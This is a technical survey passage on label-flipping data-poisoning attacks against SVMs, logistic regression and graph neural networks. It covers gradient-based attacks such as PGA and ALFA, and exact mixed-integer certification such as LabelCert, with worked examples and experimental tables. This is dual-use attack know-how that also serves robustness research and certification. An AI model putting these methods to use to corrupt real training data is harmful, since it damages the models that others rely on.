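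If the gradient's error stays at order $\varepsilon$ instead of shrinking, gradient steps are guaranteed only to reach a point that is stationary to within order $\varepsilon$, by a lemma in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026). This guarantee is worth very little for the fixed-coefficient gradient, because more accurate training cannot remove its error, which gave one slope the wrong sign in the earlier example with $C=100$.

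Much recent work avoids second derivatives, which helps when the lower level is a large neural network. The number of gradient evaluations these methods need depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the training objective's greatest curvature to its least. *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (Ji, 2025) proves that on the hardest problems a broad class of gradient-only methods needs at least about $\kappa^{3/2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ evaluations. *An $\Omega(\kappa_y^8\epsilon^{-6})$ Lower Bound* (Gu, Wu and Yang, 2026) raises this to $\kappa^2\varepsilon^{-2}$, and to $\kappa^8\varepsilon^{-6}$ if the gradients are noisy. For logistic regression with $C=1$ and 5,000 inputs of length 1, $\kappa$ can be as high as 1,251.

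Gradients are noisy when the attacker estimates them from random samples of the data. According to *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2026), methods that also sample second derivatives need only about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ evaluations. Lower bounds for stochastic bilevel optimization concern the worst problems in a large class, and label flipping may be easier. Still, the Hessian of a linear learner takes little computation to use, so an attacker has little reason to avoid it.

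### Hinge loss and the zero model

The hinge loss violates the smoothness condition. In the earlier SVM with one training point, $x=1$ labelled +1, and $C=4$, the trained weight under mixed losses stays at 1 until $z$ reaches 3/8, falls with slope −8 until $z=5/8$, and then stays at −1. If the attacker wants a low weight, a gradient method that starts from the clean label stops there because the slope is zero. The clean label is therefore a stationary point, even though flipping it would change the weight from 1 to −1.

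Smoothing the hinge, as Koh and Liang did, restores the conditions but worsens the constants. The curvature of their smoothed hinge can reach $1/(4t)$, which is 2.5 for $t=0.1$ and 250 for $t=0.001$. A smaller $t$ brings the curve closer to the hinge, but $L$ can then be larger, in which case the bound allows more steps.

An attacker can also treat the SVM's training as a smooth problem with constraints, such as $0\le\alpha_i\le C$ in its dual. *A Barrier Function Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Coupled Lower-Level Constraints* (2024) replaces such constraints with a smooth term that grows near the boundary. Its method reaches a stationary point of the resulting problem in about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Assuming strong convexity, the method in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems*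 (2026) needs about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ evaluations to find a point that approximately satisfies the optimality conditions. The SVM's dual is strongly convex only if its kernel matrix is invertible, and a linear kernel's matrix is not invertible when there are more training points than features.

The cosine causes trouble near $w=0$, whatever the loss, because the factor $1/\|w\|$ in its gradient grows without limit as $w$ shrinks.

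The attacker can check in advance whether this will happen. With mixed losses, the trained model is zero exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^n(1-2z_i)\,y_ix_i=0 .$$

Each unit of budget changes this sum by at most $2R$, where $R$ is the length of the longest input. If the clean sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$ is longer than $2BR$, no allowed $z$ gives a zero model, and the cosine is smooth at every point the method can reach. With 5,000 inputs of length at most 1 and a budget of 50, the average of $y_ix_i$ must be longer than 0.02, which is a mild requirement. With a budget of 1,500, it must be longer than 0.6, and many datasets would not meet that requirement.

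### Three gaps between the method and the best attack

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems cover only part of the distance from the method's output to the best real attack.

**Reaching a stationary point.** This is the gap that the rates above describe. More steps and more accurate training close it.

**From a stationary point to the best relaxed solution.** Here the theorems give no help, and the loss can be large. Suppose a least-squares learner with one weight, no bias and $C=\tfrac12$ has training points at $x=3$, labelled +1, and $x=2$, labelled −1. The attacker may flip one label and wants a high squared loss on the clean data. The trained weight is

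$$w=\frac{1-6z_1+4z_2}{14},$$

and the clean loss is $2-2w+13w^2$. Flipping the first label lowers $w$ and raises the loss from 1.92 to 4.37. Flipping the second raises $w$, and the loss becomes 2.94. Both flips are local maxima. A gradient method that starts at $z=(0,0)$ finds the better one, but from $(0.1,0.3)$ it climbs to the worse one and stays there.

The gap between the best relaxed solution and the best attack using whole flips vanishes when the objective is convex in $z$ and $B$ is a whole number, because some set of whole flips is then a best relaxed solution. Otherwise the gap can be large. In the example where PGA cycles, the relaxed problem reaches a cosine of 1 at $z=(0.4,0)$, while the best attack using whole flips is to flip nothing, with a cosine of 0.83.

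A small gradient does not show how large the last two gaps are. To measure them, the attacker needs a bound on the best attack, which only a global method can prove.

### Moving all the flips at once

For a convex objective, the attacker can avoid step sizes, projection and rounding. In each round, the attacker replaces the current set of flips with the labels that have the $B$ largest positive gradient entries, or with all the labels that have positive entries if there are fewer than $B$. The attacker then retrains, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the new set offers no first-order improvement over the current one.

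The objective never falls. Let $z$ be the current flips and $z'$ the new ones. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so

$$F(z')\ge F(z)+\nabla F(z)\cdot(z'-z).$$

The last term cannot be negative, because $z'$ maximises $\nabla F(z)\cdot a$ over all allowed $a$, including $z$. As long as this term is positive, the objective strictly increases, so no set of flips can recur. There are finitely many sets, so the method must stop, and it stops at a stationary point that is also a real attack.

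In the example with $x=3$ and $x=2$, this method goes from the clean labels to the better flip in one move. If it starts with the worse flip, it stays there, so it still needs several starting points.

The argument holds only if $F$ is convex and its exact gradient is available. Least squares meets both conditions with any attacker's objective that is convex in $w$. The argument fails for the cosine. In the cycling example, this method would also alternate between the clean labels and the first flip, lowering the cosine from 0.83 to 0.55 on every second move. With such an objective, the attacker should accept a move only if retraining confirms an improvement, and otherwise try a smaller change.

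ALFA is a method of the same kind. Xiao and colleagues describe it as alternating between training a model with the flips held fixed and choosing flips with the model held fixed. It minimises the training loss on the contaminated labels minus the original model's loss on the same labels. Once the model has adjusted to the flips, the training loss is the concave function $V(z)$ from earlier, and the original model's loss is linear in $z$, so the objective is concave. Minimising a concave function is the same as maximising a convex one, so the tangent argument applies and no round of ALFA makes the objective worse. However, a low value of the objective does not guarantee a high loss on clean data.

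### Counting trainings

PGA trains the victim's model once per step, and these training runs take up most of its running time. How long each run takes depends heavily on the kernel. Spambase, one of the datasets Zhao and colleagues use, has 4,601 emails with 57 features each. A linear solver needs about 262,000 multiplications to go through the data once. A kernel solver that goes through the whole kernel matrix needs about 21 million, or about 80 times as many.

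Zhao and colleagues found that PGA scales much better than ALFA, which they attribute to ALFA solving two optimisation problems per iteration, both of which grow with the dataset. The difference may be partly due to the implementation. One problem is a linear program, which can be solved by sorting the coefficients and choosing the $B$ labels with the most negative ones. The other is training an SVM on two weighted copies of each point, which a fast linear solver can handle.

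The implicit gradient requires solving one additional linear system per step. For logistic regression on Spambase, the Hessian has only 58 rows, including one for the bias, so the system is quick to solve. With many features, the attacker can follow Pedregosa and use the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies the Hessian by vectors without ever forming it. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as two passes through the data.

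The extra system can still become expensive. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, timed gradient attacks that insert new points into the training data of linear classifiers, with $C=1$:

| Data | Features | Inserted points | Attack on SVM | Attack on logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4s and 0s | 784 | 100 | 123 s | 261 s |
| Photos of frogs and ships | 3,072 | 75 | 116 s | 16,851 s |

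The attack on logistic regression took more than four and a half hours on the photos, while the attack on the SVM took about as long as before. This is probably because the logistic system grows with the number of features, while the SVM's grows with the number of margin points. A heuristic that Cinà and colleagues designed to avoid retraining took 7 to 11 seconds in all four cases. These attacks insert points rather than flip labels, so only their running times are relevant here.

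Restarts multiply the number of trainings PGA needs. Zhao and colleagues report the best of 50 runs of PGA. If each run took 100 steps, for example, the 50 runs would require 5,000 trainings. Their random baseline is also the best of 50 attempts, but each attempt needs only one training, so PGA would have used 100 times as many.

The value of restarts depends on how often a single run succeeds. If one run in twenty finds a good attack, 50 independent runs all fail about 8% of the time, compared with about 61% if only one run in a hundred does.

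A greedy search that tries every possible next flip is much slower than PGA. To choose 100 flips among 1,000 points, it trains 1,000 models for the first flip, 999 for the second and so on down to 901, for a total of 95,050. At 10 milliseconds per training, this takes about 16 minutes, compared with 50 seconds for PGA's 5,000 trainings. Least squares is an exception because it needs no retraining.

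### Warm starts

Xiao and colleagues suggest a warm start for alfa-cr, in which the labels change smoothly. They propose an active-set solver that tracks which coefficients are at 0 or $C$ and starts from the previous $\alpha$ instead of from scratch.

For logistic regression, flipping $q$ labels moves the trained weights by at most $CqR$, where $R$ bounds the length of the inputs. With $C=0.01$, $R=1$ and one flip, the old weights are within 0.01 of the new ones. If a solver takes the same time for each further decimal digit of accuracy, getting within $10^{-6}$ of the solution requires four more digits from the old weights (a warm start), compared with six from a starting point at distance 1, so the warm start saves a third of the time. It saves a larger share when less accuracy is enough, as in the early steps of Pedregosa's method.

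In an SVM with an unpenalised bias, the coefficients must satisfy $\sum_i\alpha_iy'_i=0$. Flipping the label of a point with coefficient $\alpha_i$ changes this sum by $2\alpha_i$, so the solver needs an extra step to restore the equality before it can continue from the old solution.

PGA can skip training completely after any step that leaves its labels unchanged, and reuse the previous model and gradient.

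### Regression responses, where nothing needs rounding

The gap between relaxed and real attacks disappears if the attacker can change training values by any amount. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) tests such an attack on regression, where the model predicts a number, called the response, instead of a class. The attacker perturbs the training responses to raise the model's squared error on a separate validation set. The squared perturbations may sum to at most 100, roughly 1% to 5% of the sum of the squared responses.

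The victim penalises the squares and the absolute values of its weights. The absolute values have kinks, so the trained model is not a smooth function of the responses. Solla and Royset add a small quadratic term to the training problem and replace its kinked part with a smooth approximation. At each step they draw random points near the current attack, solve the modified training problem at each one and combine the gradients into one direction. Sampling helps because a gradient from one side of a kink can be misleading on the other. The method shrinks these modifications and the sampling region over the run.

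The experiments used synthetic data with 50 features and between 50 and 250 training points. The table gives averages over five datasets with 100 training points, computed on a laptop. The clean model's validation error was 8.48.

| Method | Time | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 samples per step | 34.3 s | 16.8 | 13.4 |
| 5 samples per step | 2.9 s | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| Best of 2,000 random perturbations | 26.2 s | 11.3 | 10.7 |

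The attack roughly doubled the validation error. The convergence theorem requires at least 101 samples here, one more than the number of perturbed responses. Using only five samples took a twelfth of the time, and the validation error differed by less than 3% across all dataset sizes.

Solla and Royset's theorem covers kinked losses, which Pedregosa's does not, and an SVM with mixed hinge losses can be written in the form it requires. It shows that the method's limit points are stationary for a version of the problem that penalises constraint violations, provided the training problem is well behaved at the limit. Solla and Royset leave the convergence rate for future work.

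The experiment also does not show how close the attack came to optimal, since the only outside comparison was with random search. A version of the problem without the absolute-value penalty would allow a check, because the weights would then be affine in the responses and the attacker would be maximising a convex quadratic function over a ball. Standard eigenvalue methods find the global optimum of that problem, even though its counterpart with whole flips can be NP-hard.

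## Exact solutions by mixed-integer programming

The methods described so far can find a strong attack, but they don't show how close it is to the best one. A mixed-integer solver can prove that an attack is the best, or at least bound how much better another could be. Standard solvers accept only one level of optimisation, so the attacker must first turn the bilevel program into a single-level one.

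### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

A model solves a convex training problem if and only if it satisfies the problem's optimality (KKT) conditions. The attacker can therefore replace the inner problem with these conditions as constraints. In the toll-bridge example, the commuter's problem becomes the equation $x=10-t$ for tolls up to 10, and the owner maximises $tx$ subject to it.

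Sabanayagam and colleagues do this for the SVM in a method they call LabelCert. Their SVM has no bias, and they work with its dual problem. If $m_i$ is the margin of point $i$ on its contaminated label, the conditions are

$$m_i-1=u_i-v_i,\qquad u_i\,\alpha_i=0,\qquad v_i\,(C-\alpha_i)=0,$$

with $0\le\alpha_i\le C$ and $u_i,v_i\ge0$. The new variables $u_i$ and $v_i$ are multipliers for the lower and upper limits on $\alpha_i$. At a solution, $u_i$ is the amount by which the margin exceeds 1, and $v_i$ is the point's hinge loss. The last two equations are complementarity conditions, which require at least one factor in each product to be zero.

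The replacement preserves the best attacks if some $\alpha$ lies strictly inside all its limits. Setting every $\alpha_i$ to $C/2$ meets this condition for any labels.

An earlier example had an SVM with $C=0.5$ and training points at $x=1$ and $x=3$, both labelled +1. Flipping the second label lowers the weight from 0.5 to −0.33. The conditions hold in both cases:

| Labels | Point | Margin | $\alpha$ | $u$ | $v$ |
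|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $x=1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clean | $x=3$ | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second flipped | $x=1$ | −0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Second flipped | $x=3$ | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

### Making the program linear

The single-level program still contains products of variables, such as those in the margin:

$$m_i=y'_i\sum_j y'_j\,\alpha_j\,K_{ij}.$$

Because a label has only two possible values, LabelCert can replace these products with new variables and no approximation. Let $a_j$ stand for $y'_j\alpha_j$. The inequalities

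$$-\alpha_j\le a_j\le\alpha_j,\qquad \alpha_j-C(1-y'_j)\le a_j\le C(1+y'_j)-\alpha_j$$

force $a_j=\alpha_j$ when the label is 1 and $a_j=-\alpha_j$ when it is −1. Similar inequalities define $R_{ij}=y'_i\,a_j$. The margin is then $\sum_jR_{ij}K_{ij}$, which is linear because the kernel values are fixed numbers.

This adds $n^2$ variables $R_{ij}$. Multiplying $y'_i$ by the whole score $\sum_ja_jK_{ij}$ instead would add only $n$ variables, but the solver's relaxation would generally be looser.

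For the complementarity conditions, LabelCert gives each training point two binary variables, $s_i$ and $t_i$, and two large constants, $M_i$ and $M'_i$:

$$u_i\le M_i s_i,\quad \alpha_i\le C(1-s_i),\qquad v_i\le M'_i t_i,\quad \alpha_i\ge C t_i .$$

Setting $s_i=1$ makes the point a reserve point with $\alpha_i=0$, and setting $t_i=1$ makes it an error point with $\alpha_i=C$. If both are 0, the point's margin is exactly 1. The implicit gradient of the SVM is derived by assuming that no point moves between these sets. Here, the solver determines each point's set along with the flips.

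To attack one test point, the solver minimises $\sum_ia_iK_{ti}$, the point's score in favour of its original class. This is a mixed-integer linear program with $3n$ binary variables, and a joint attack adds one more for each test point.

Gosch and colleagues had used the same approach for attacks that alter inputs. These attacks make the kernel values variables too, so the program multiplies pairs of continuous variables, and they had to relax it. Their method can prove some predictions safe, but when it cannot, an attack may or may not exist.

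The cosine objective of Zhao and colleagues isn't linear, but a short derivation adapts the method to it. For a chosen $c\ge0$, the attacker maximises $w\cdot w^*$ subject to

$$w\cdot w^*\ge c\,\|w\|\,\|w^*\| .$$

If the maximum is positive, some attack reaches a cosine of at least $c$, and solving the problem again for different values of $c$ locates the best cosine. The added constraint is convex when $c \ge 0$, and many mixed-integer solvers accept it. It is not convex when $c$ is negative, so the method can't be used for availability attacks with small budgets, which start from a cosine of −1 and may never reach 0.

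### Constants that are large enough

The constants must allow every value of $u_i$ and $v_i$ that a permitted attack could produce. Since each $\alpha_j$ is at most $C$, no margin can exceed $C\sum_j|K_{ij}|$ in absolute value. LabelCert therefore uses

$$M_i=C\sum_j|K_{ij}|-1,\qquad M'_i=C\sum_j|K_{ij}|+1 .$$

(If $M_i$ is never positive, we are back in the small-$C$ case that a sort can solve.)

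In the two-point example, the constant for the first point's hinge loss is 3. Suppose the attacker guesses 1 instead, because the loss on the clean labels is only 0.5. Flipping either label raises this loss to 1.33, so the program wrongly excludes both flips. A defender who relied on the solver's result would then have a false guarantee that no single flip changes the weight, when one of them makes it negative.

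*Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (Pineda and Morales, 2018) gives an example of this error that is hard to notice. The best value is 102, which requires a multiplier of 100, but a solver reports 1 if the constant is 50. Engineers commonly check such constants by looking for variables that have reached their limits, but that would not reveal the error here because the false solution stays well inside the limits.

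Valid constants are hard to choose in general. For linear bilevel problems, *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that the multipliers are solutions of the lower level's dual problem, so the constants must bound those solutions. Deciding whether given constants are valid is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) shows that valid constants can be computed efficiently, though they may be far larger than necessary. LabelCert avoids this difficulty because its lower level is already the SVM's dual. Its multipliers are therefore excess margins and losses, which are easy to bound.

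### Branch and bound

A solver usually handles such programs by branch and bound. It first lets every binary variable take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program. The optimum of this relaxation is at least as good for the attacker as any real attack. The solver then picks a binary variable, creates one branch where it is 0 and another where it is 1, and solves the relaxation in each. It can discard a branch if the relaxed optimum there is no better than an attack it has already found.

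Suppose that in the two-point example the attacker may flip one label and wants the lowest weight. With LabelCert's constants, the first relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.19. Keeping the second label unchanged raises the bound to −0.17. Flipping the second label achieves a weight of −0.33, which is lower, so the solver can discard the branch where that label is unchanged without trying to flip the first label.

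The solver keeps track of the best attack found so far and the dual bound, which is the most damage that the remaining branches could still reach. No attack within the budget can exceed this bound, so an attack is optimal when its damage equals the bound. If the solver stops early, it still gives the attacker a working attack and the defender a valid limit on the damage.

Oversized constants are safe but make the bound much weaker. The second point has $u=0.5$ on the clean labels, so its $\alpha$ must be zero. With $M=5$, the relaxation allows $s=0.1$, and $\alpha$ can reach $0.9C$. With $M=500$, it allows $s=0.001$, and $\alpha$ can reach $0.999C$, so the complementarity condition has almost no effect.

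Multiplying all the constants in the example by 100 lowers the value of the first relaxation from −1.19 to −1.49, close to the −1.5 the solver would get with no training conditions. The value for the branch where the second label stays unflipped falls from −0.17 to −0.49, so the solver can no longer discard that branch.

Even valid constants grow with $C$ and the number of training points, so problems with large datasets or weakly regularised models tend to be harder to solve.

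### The link to wide neural networks

LabelCert works with any kernel, and one choice extends it to neural networks. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ is

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\big],$$

where the average is over random initial parameters. The kernel value is large when a training step on one input also changes the output for the other input a lot.

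In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that these gradients hardly change. The network then behaves like a linear classifier whose features are the gradients. If it is trained on the hinge loss plus a penalty on the last layer's weights, it makes the same predictions as an SVM with the NTK and no bias.

The equivalence is exact only in the limit of infinite width. For a network of width $h$, the outputs differ from the SVM's by at most order $\ln h/\sqrt h$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $h$ grows. The theory does not give the constants in this bound, so we cannot use it to calculate how wide a particular network must be. A prediction with a score near zero might be safe in the infinite network but not in a finite one. For an ordinary kernel SVM, LabelCert is exact without this qualification.

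### What LabelCert found

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and a standard neural network that ignores the links. Usually only a few nodes have labels, which suits an exact method. Most of their datasets had ten labelled nodes per class. With two classes of that size, the program has 60 binary variables for an attack on a single test node and 110 for a joint attack on 50.

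On two-class versions of the citation datasets Cora-ML and Citeseer, solving the program for one test node took a few seconds to a few minutes. Joint attacks on Cora-ML took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put LabelCert's practical limit at a few hundred training points.

The table shows the percentage of test predictions that stay the same under the worst joint attack. The model is a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph neural network. Polblogs is a network of political blogs.

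| Flips allowed, out of 20 labels | Cora-ML, two classes | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 4.4% |

On Polblogs, an attacker who can flip six labels does no more damage than one who can flip three. A weak attack cannot explain this plateau, because the solver found the best attack at every budget. Sabanayagam and colleagues consider the cause unclear. One guess is that a few flips may be enough to make the model put nearly every node in one class, while changing the remaining predictions takes many more.

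Exact results also allow a fair comparison of models. With one label flip aimed at each test node separately, 79.1% of Cora-ML nodes were correctly classified and provably safe under the most robust design, compared with 22.7% under the standard network without links. The ranking of the graph networks differed between datasets.

With more than two classes, the number of binary variables grows in proportion to the class count. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also tried a relaxation that treats the classifier for each class separately. On Citeseer, its results were within 0.6 percentage points of the exact ones. On the full Cora-ML dataset, the exact program did not finish in a reasonable time, which they attribute to larger values of $C$. The relaxation took about 20 minutes per node.

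### Encoding the training steps

LabelCert assumes that the victim trains to the exact optimum. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode the individual steps of gradient descent instead. For a linear classifier with hinge loss, each step has the form

$$w^{(t)}=w^{(t-1)}+\frac{\eta}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal B}h_i\,y'_i\,x_i ,$$

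where $\mathcal B$ is the batch of training points used in that step and $\eta$ is the step size. The binary variable $h_i$ is 1 if the point's margin is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Every point needs a new $h_i$ each time it appears in a batch, so one pass through 100 points adds 100 binary variables. The program also contains products of variables, which makes it quadratic.

(The paper uses labels 0 and 1 and prints a slope of $-2\tilde y\,h$ for the hinge loss, where $\tilde y$ is the contaminated label. This would give points in class 0 no influence on training. The correct slope is $-(2\tilde y-1)\,h$, and the equation above follows it.)

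This approach covers finite neural networks and training that stops early, and it doesn't require convexity. However, the result holds only for fixed initial weights and a fixed order of the data, and a different order could change the best attack. For a strongly convex learner trained to its optimum, the optimality conditions give a result that holds for every solver and every data order.

All the experiments in the paper used a single linear layer. For label flips, the data were 100 two-dimensional points in two crescent shapes, expanded to nine polynomial features, with 40 test points. The solver had one hour and eight processor threads. It found a provably optimal attack for budgets of up to five flips. For six or more, it reached the time limit but still returned a valid bound on the damage.

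By the earlier estimate, trying every set of up to five flips would take about 22 hours. The exact method is faster, but it has not solved problems with flip budgets much larger than brute force can handle.

Sosnin and colleagues help the solver with a local search over flips. The flips determine the trained model, but a general solver doesn't use this fact and may branch for a long time on variables inside the training process. The local search starts from the solver's best attack and swaps a few flipped labels for the same number of unflipped ones. It retrains the model for many candidate attacks in parallel on a graphics processor and immediately returns any improvement to the solver. With five flips among 100 points, there are 475 ways to swap one label and 44,650 ways to swap two.

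If no swap helps, the search allows larger swaps. For budgets of up to about four flips, it can try every possible attack and so prove which is best without the solver's bound.

They also tightened the constants. The most important ones bound the scores of the test points, because errors in these bounds build up over the training steps. They introduced one auxiliary input that can stand for any test point, so finding the highest and lowest possible scores meant solving two problems in total, rather than two hard problems for each test point.

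They tested these changes on 80 flowers from the Iris dataset, with an attacker who could replace eight training points entirely. Tightening made the bound improve faster but had little effect on the attack found. The local search quickly found strong attacks, and combining it with tightening greatly shortened the time needed to prove optimality.

### Logistic regression and convex conjugates

Moreira Costa and colleagues developed a single-level program for logistic regression. Their attacker adds new training points instead of flipping labels. The labels of these points are fixed in advance, and the attacker chooses their inputs to maximise the loss on the clean data.

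In the notation used here, the optimality condition for logistic regression is

$$w=C\sum_i p_i\,y_i\,x_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}} .$$

The formula for $p_i$ is an S-shaped curve, and a solver can only approximate it loosely until it has divided the range of $m_i$ into small pieces. Moreira Costa and colleagues avoid the curve by using a property of convex conjugates. With $L(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $H(p)=p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$,

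$$L(m)+H(p)+p\,m\ge0\quad\text{for all } m \text{ and all } p\in[0,1],$$

with equality exactly when $p=1/(1+e^m)$.

Taking the inner product of the optimality condition with $w$ gives $\sum_ip_im_i=\|w\|^2/C$. Summing the inequality over all points therefore shows that

$$\sum_i\big[L(m_i)+H(p_i)\big]+\frac{\|w\|^2}{C}$$

can never be negative. The program requires it to be at most zero. Every term in the sum of inequalities must then be zero, so every $p_i$ has its correct value. A single convex constraint has replaced all the S-shaped curves. The same identity turns the clean loss, a convex function that is hard to maximise, into a concave one.

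The only remaining difficulty is that the program multiplies the inputs the attacker chooses by other variables. After a change of variables, the solver replaces each product with a McCormick envelope, which consists of four linear inequalities based on the ranges of the two factors. It then divides the ranges into smaller pieces to tighten the envelopes.

Moreira Costa and colleagues compared this program with a direct version that keeps the S-shaped curves. They used eight datasets with 64 to 1,380 training points and added 5% to 20% more points. None of the 128 one-hour runs proved an attack optimal. The table gives losses on the clean data for attacks that add 5%.

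| Dataset | Best attack found | Limit from the direct version | Limit from the convex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer biopsies | 45.6 | 149.0 | 73.8 |
| Banknotes | 210.0 | 300.1 | 248.6 |
| Spambase | 913.0 | 1,004.4 | 967.4 |
| Stock market | 262.0 | 273.1 | 272.9 |

The bounds for the direct version come from a formula that needs no solver. The solver's bound was never better, and for the biopsies it was 3,017. Tighter ranges for the variables lowered it to 662, which is still useless. The convex version gave a tighter bound than the formula in all 32 combinations of dataset and budget, although only slightly on the stock market data. The two versions found nearly identical attacks in most cases, so the benefit of the convex version was almost entirely in the bound.

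### From chosen inputs to flipped labels

The convex reformulation should suit label flips better than the problem it was designed for, as the following derivation shows. Let $m_i$ be the margin on the original label, and define $p_i$ from it as before. Under the logistic loss, a flip adds only a linear term to the training objective, so the optimality condition becomes

$$w=C\sum_i(p_i-z_i)\,y_i\,x_i .$$

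This is already linear in $w$, $p$ and $z$. Repeating the argument gives the constraint

$$\sum_i\big[L(m_i)+H(p_i)+z_i\,m_i\big]+\frac{\|w\|^2}{C}\le0 .$$

Only the products $z_im_i$ are not convex. Each multiplies a binary variable by a continuous one, so its McCormick envelope is exact. The clean loss is again concave once new variables replace these products.

The program has $n$ binary variables and $n$ products, whereas LabelCert has $3n$ binary variables and about $n^2$ products. The program has no complementarity conditions, and the solver branches only on the label flips. The derivation does not show how quickly a solver would finish.

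The envelopes still need limits on the margins. An argument that Moreira Costa and colleagues use for injected points gives $\|w\|^2\le Cn\log2$ for any labels. With $C=1$ and 100 inputs of length 1, no margin can exceed 8.3 in absolute value. The attacker could tighten this limit by finding the largest and smallest value of each margin in the relaxed program. Moreira Costa and colleagues used similar preprocessing to reduce their margin ranges to between 5% and 38% of the original width. This barely improved the bound from their convex version, where these margins do not appear in any product. With label flips, the margins do appear in products, so tightening should help more.

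## How strong the computed attacks are, and how well they transfer

Exact solvers have found provably best attacks only for small training sets. For larger ones, researchers compare heuristics by flipping the labels each one picks, training the victim model and counting its errors. This count is a lower bound on the worst possible damage, because a better choice of flips might cause more errors.

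Dividing the fall in accuracy by the share of labels flipped gives the number of extra errors per flip, which makes experiments with different budgets easier to compare. A learner that memorises its training data makes one error per flip on that data. A figure above one means that the flips also caused errors on points whose labels the attacker did not change.

### The rival heuristics

ALFA, the attack of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, looks for labels that the new model fits well and the clean model fits badly. Let $h(m)=L(-m)-L(m)$ be the rise in the hinge loss when a flip turns the margin $m$ into $-m$. If point $i$ has margin $m_i^0$ under the clean model and $m_i$ under the current one, both on its original label, then flipping it changes ALFA's objective by

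$$C\,\big[h(m_i)-h(m_i^0)\big].$$

ALFA flips up to $B$ labels for which this is most negative, trains a model on the result, recomputes the margins and repeats. The original version chooses the flips with a linear program and trains an SVM on two weighted copies of each point. Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*, showed that when all flips cost the same, sorting can replace the linear program, and the solution either flips a label completely or leaves it unchanged. One copy of each point then has weight zero, so the weighted SVM is an ordinary SVM.

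ALFA starts with all the new model's losses set to zero, so in the first round it flips the labels with the largest $h(m_i^0)$. Since $h$ increases with the margin, these labels belong to the points that the clean model classifies most confidently. This is almost the same as furthest-first, a much simpler rule that flips the labels of the points farthest from the clean model's boundary. The two differ only in how they treat points that the clean model gets wrong.

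ALFA usually converged in 5 to 10 rounds and took about three seconds on 300 training points. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels by exhaustive search, which would have required checking more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation, so they could not measure how close ALFA's result was to the optimum.

The later paper by Xiao and colleagues also covers alfa-cr, which follows the implicit gradient, and alfa-tilt, which keeps the set of flips that rotates the SVM most. Alfa-tilt's ranking includes a term based on a randomly drawn hyperplane. This term favours points whose original labels agree with that hyperplane, so that the flips push the boundary in a common direction.

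The same paper introduces a method called correlated clusters, which starts from several random single flips and grows them into larger sets. At each step it tests single changes to the sets, makes the most damaging one, and discards the least damaging set. It measures damage by counting errors on the original training labels.

Correlated clusters is slow because it trains an SVM to test each change. It tests each possible change to a new set with probability $B/n$, so it trains about $B$ SVMs per step. With 500 points and a budget of 100 flips, it trains about 100 SVMs per step.

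The attack by Paudice and colleagues is the greedy search whose computing requirements were compared with PGA's earlier. At each step, it retrains the learner with each possible next flip and keeps the flip that raises validation loss the most. It never reverses a flip, so it can miss a pair of flips that do little damage separately but a lot together.

Vasu and colleagues first narrow the set of points to consider flipping. They fit gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, and compute a gradient for each training point that measures how strongly its loss depends on its prediction. A small gradient means that the trees fit the point well. The candidates for flipping are mostly points with small gradients, plus a few others chosen at random. Together they make up at most 50% to 70% of the data. The fastest version, sGDS, then runs ALFA's alternation on the candidates,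 replacing the linear program with a sort, and keeps the round with the highest validation error.

### SVMs with and without a kernel

In 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested ALFA on ten public datasets, each with balanced classes and 800 test points. They measured the percentage of labels an attacker had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing. The table gives some of their results for 300 training points.

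| Data | Linear: random flips | Linear: furthest-first | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random flips | RBF: furthest-first | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 42.5 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 22.6 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| letter | 41.5 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 35.3 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| dna | 43.5 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 32.6 | 19.2 |
| satimage | 46.4 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 43.4 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

The paper's figures show ALFA needing fewer flips than the other strategies with the RBF kernel but not consistently with the linear kernel, although the text claims this for both. With the RBF kernel, ALFA beat furthest-first in all 30 combinations of dataset and training-set size. With a linear SVM, furthest-first matched or beat ALFA in 14 of the 30, probably because ALFA's first round is nearly the same as furthest-first. On the dna data with a linear SVM, neither did much better than random flips. Flipping the labels nearest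 the boundary was always worse than random flipping.

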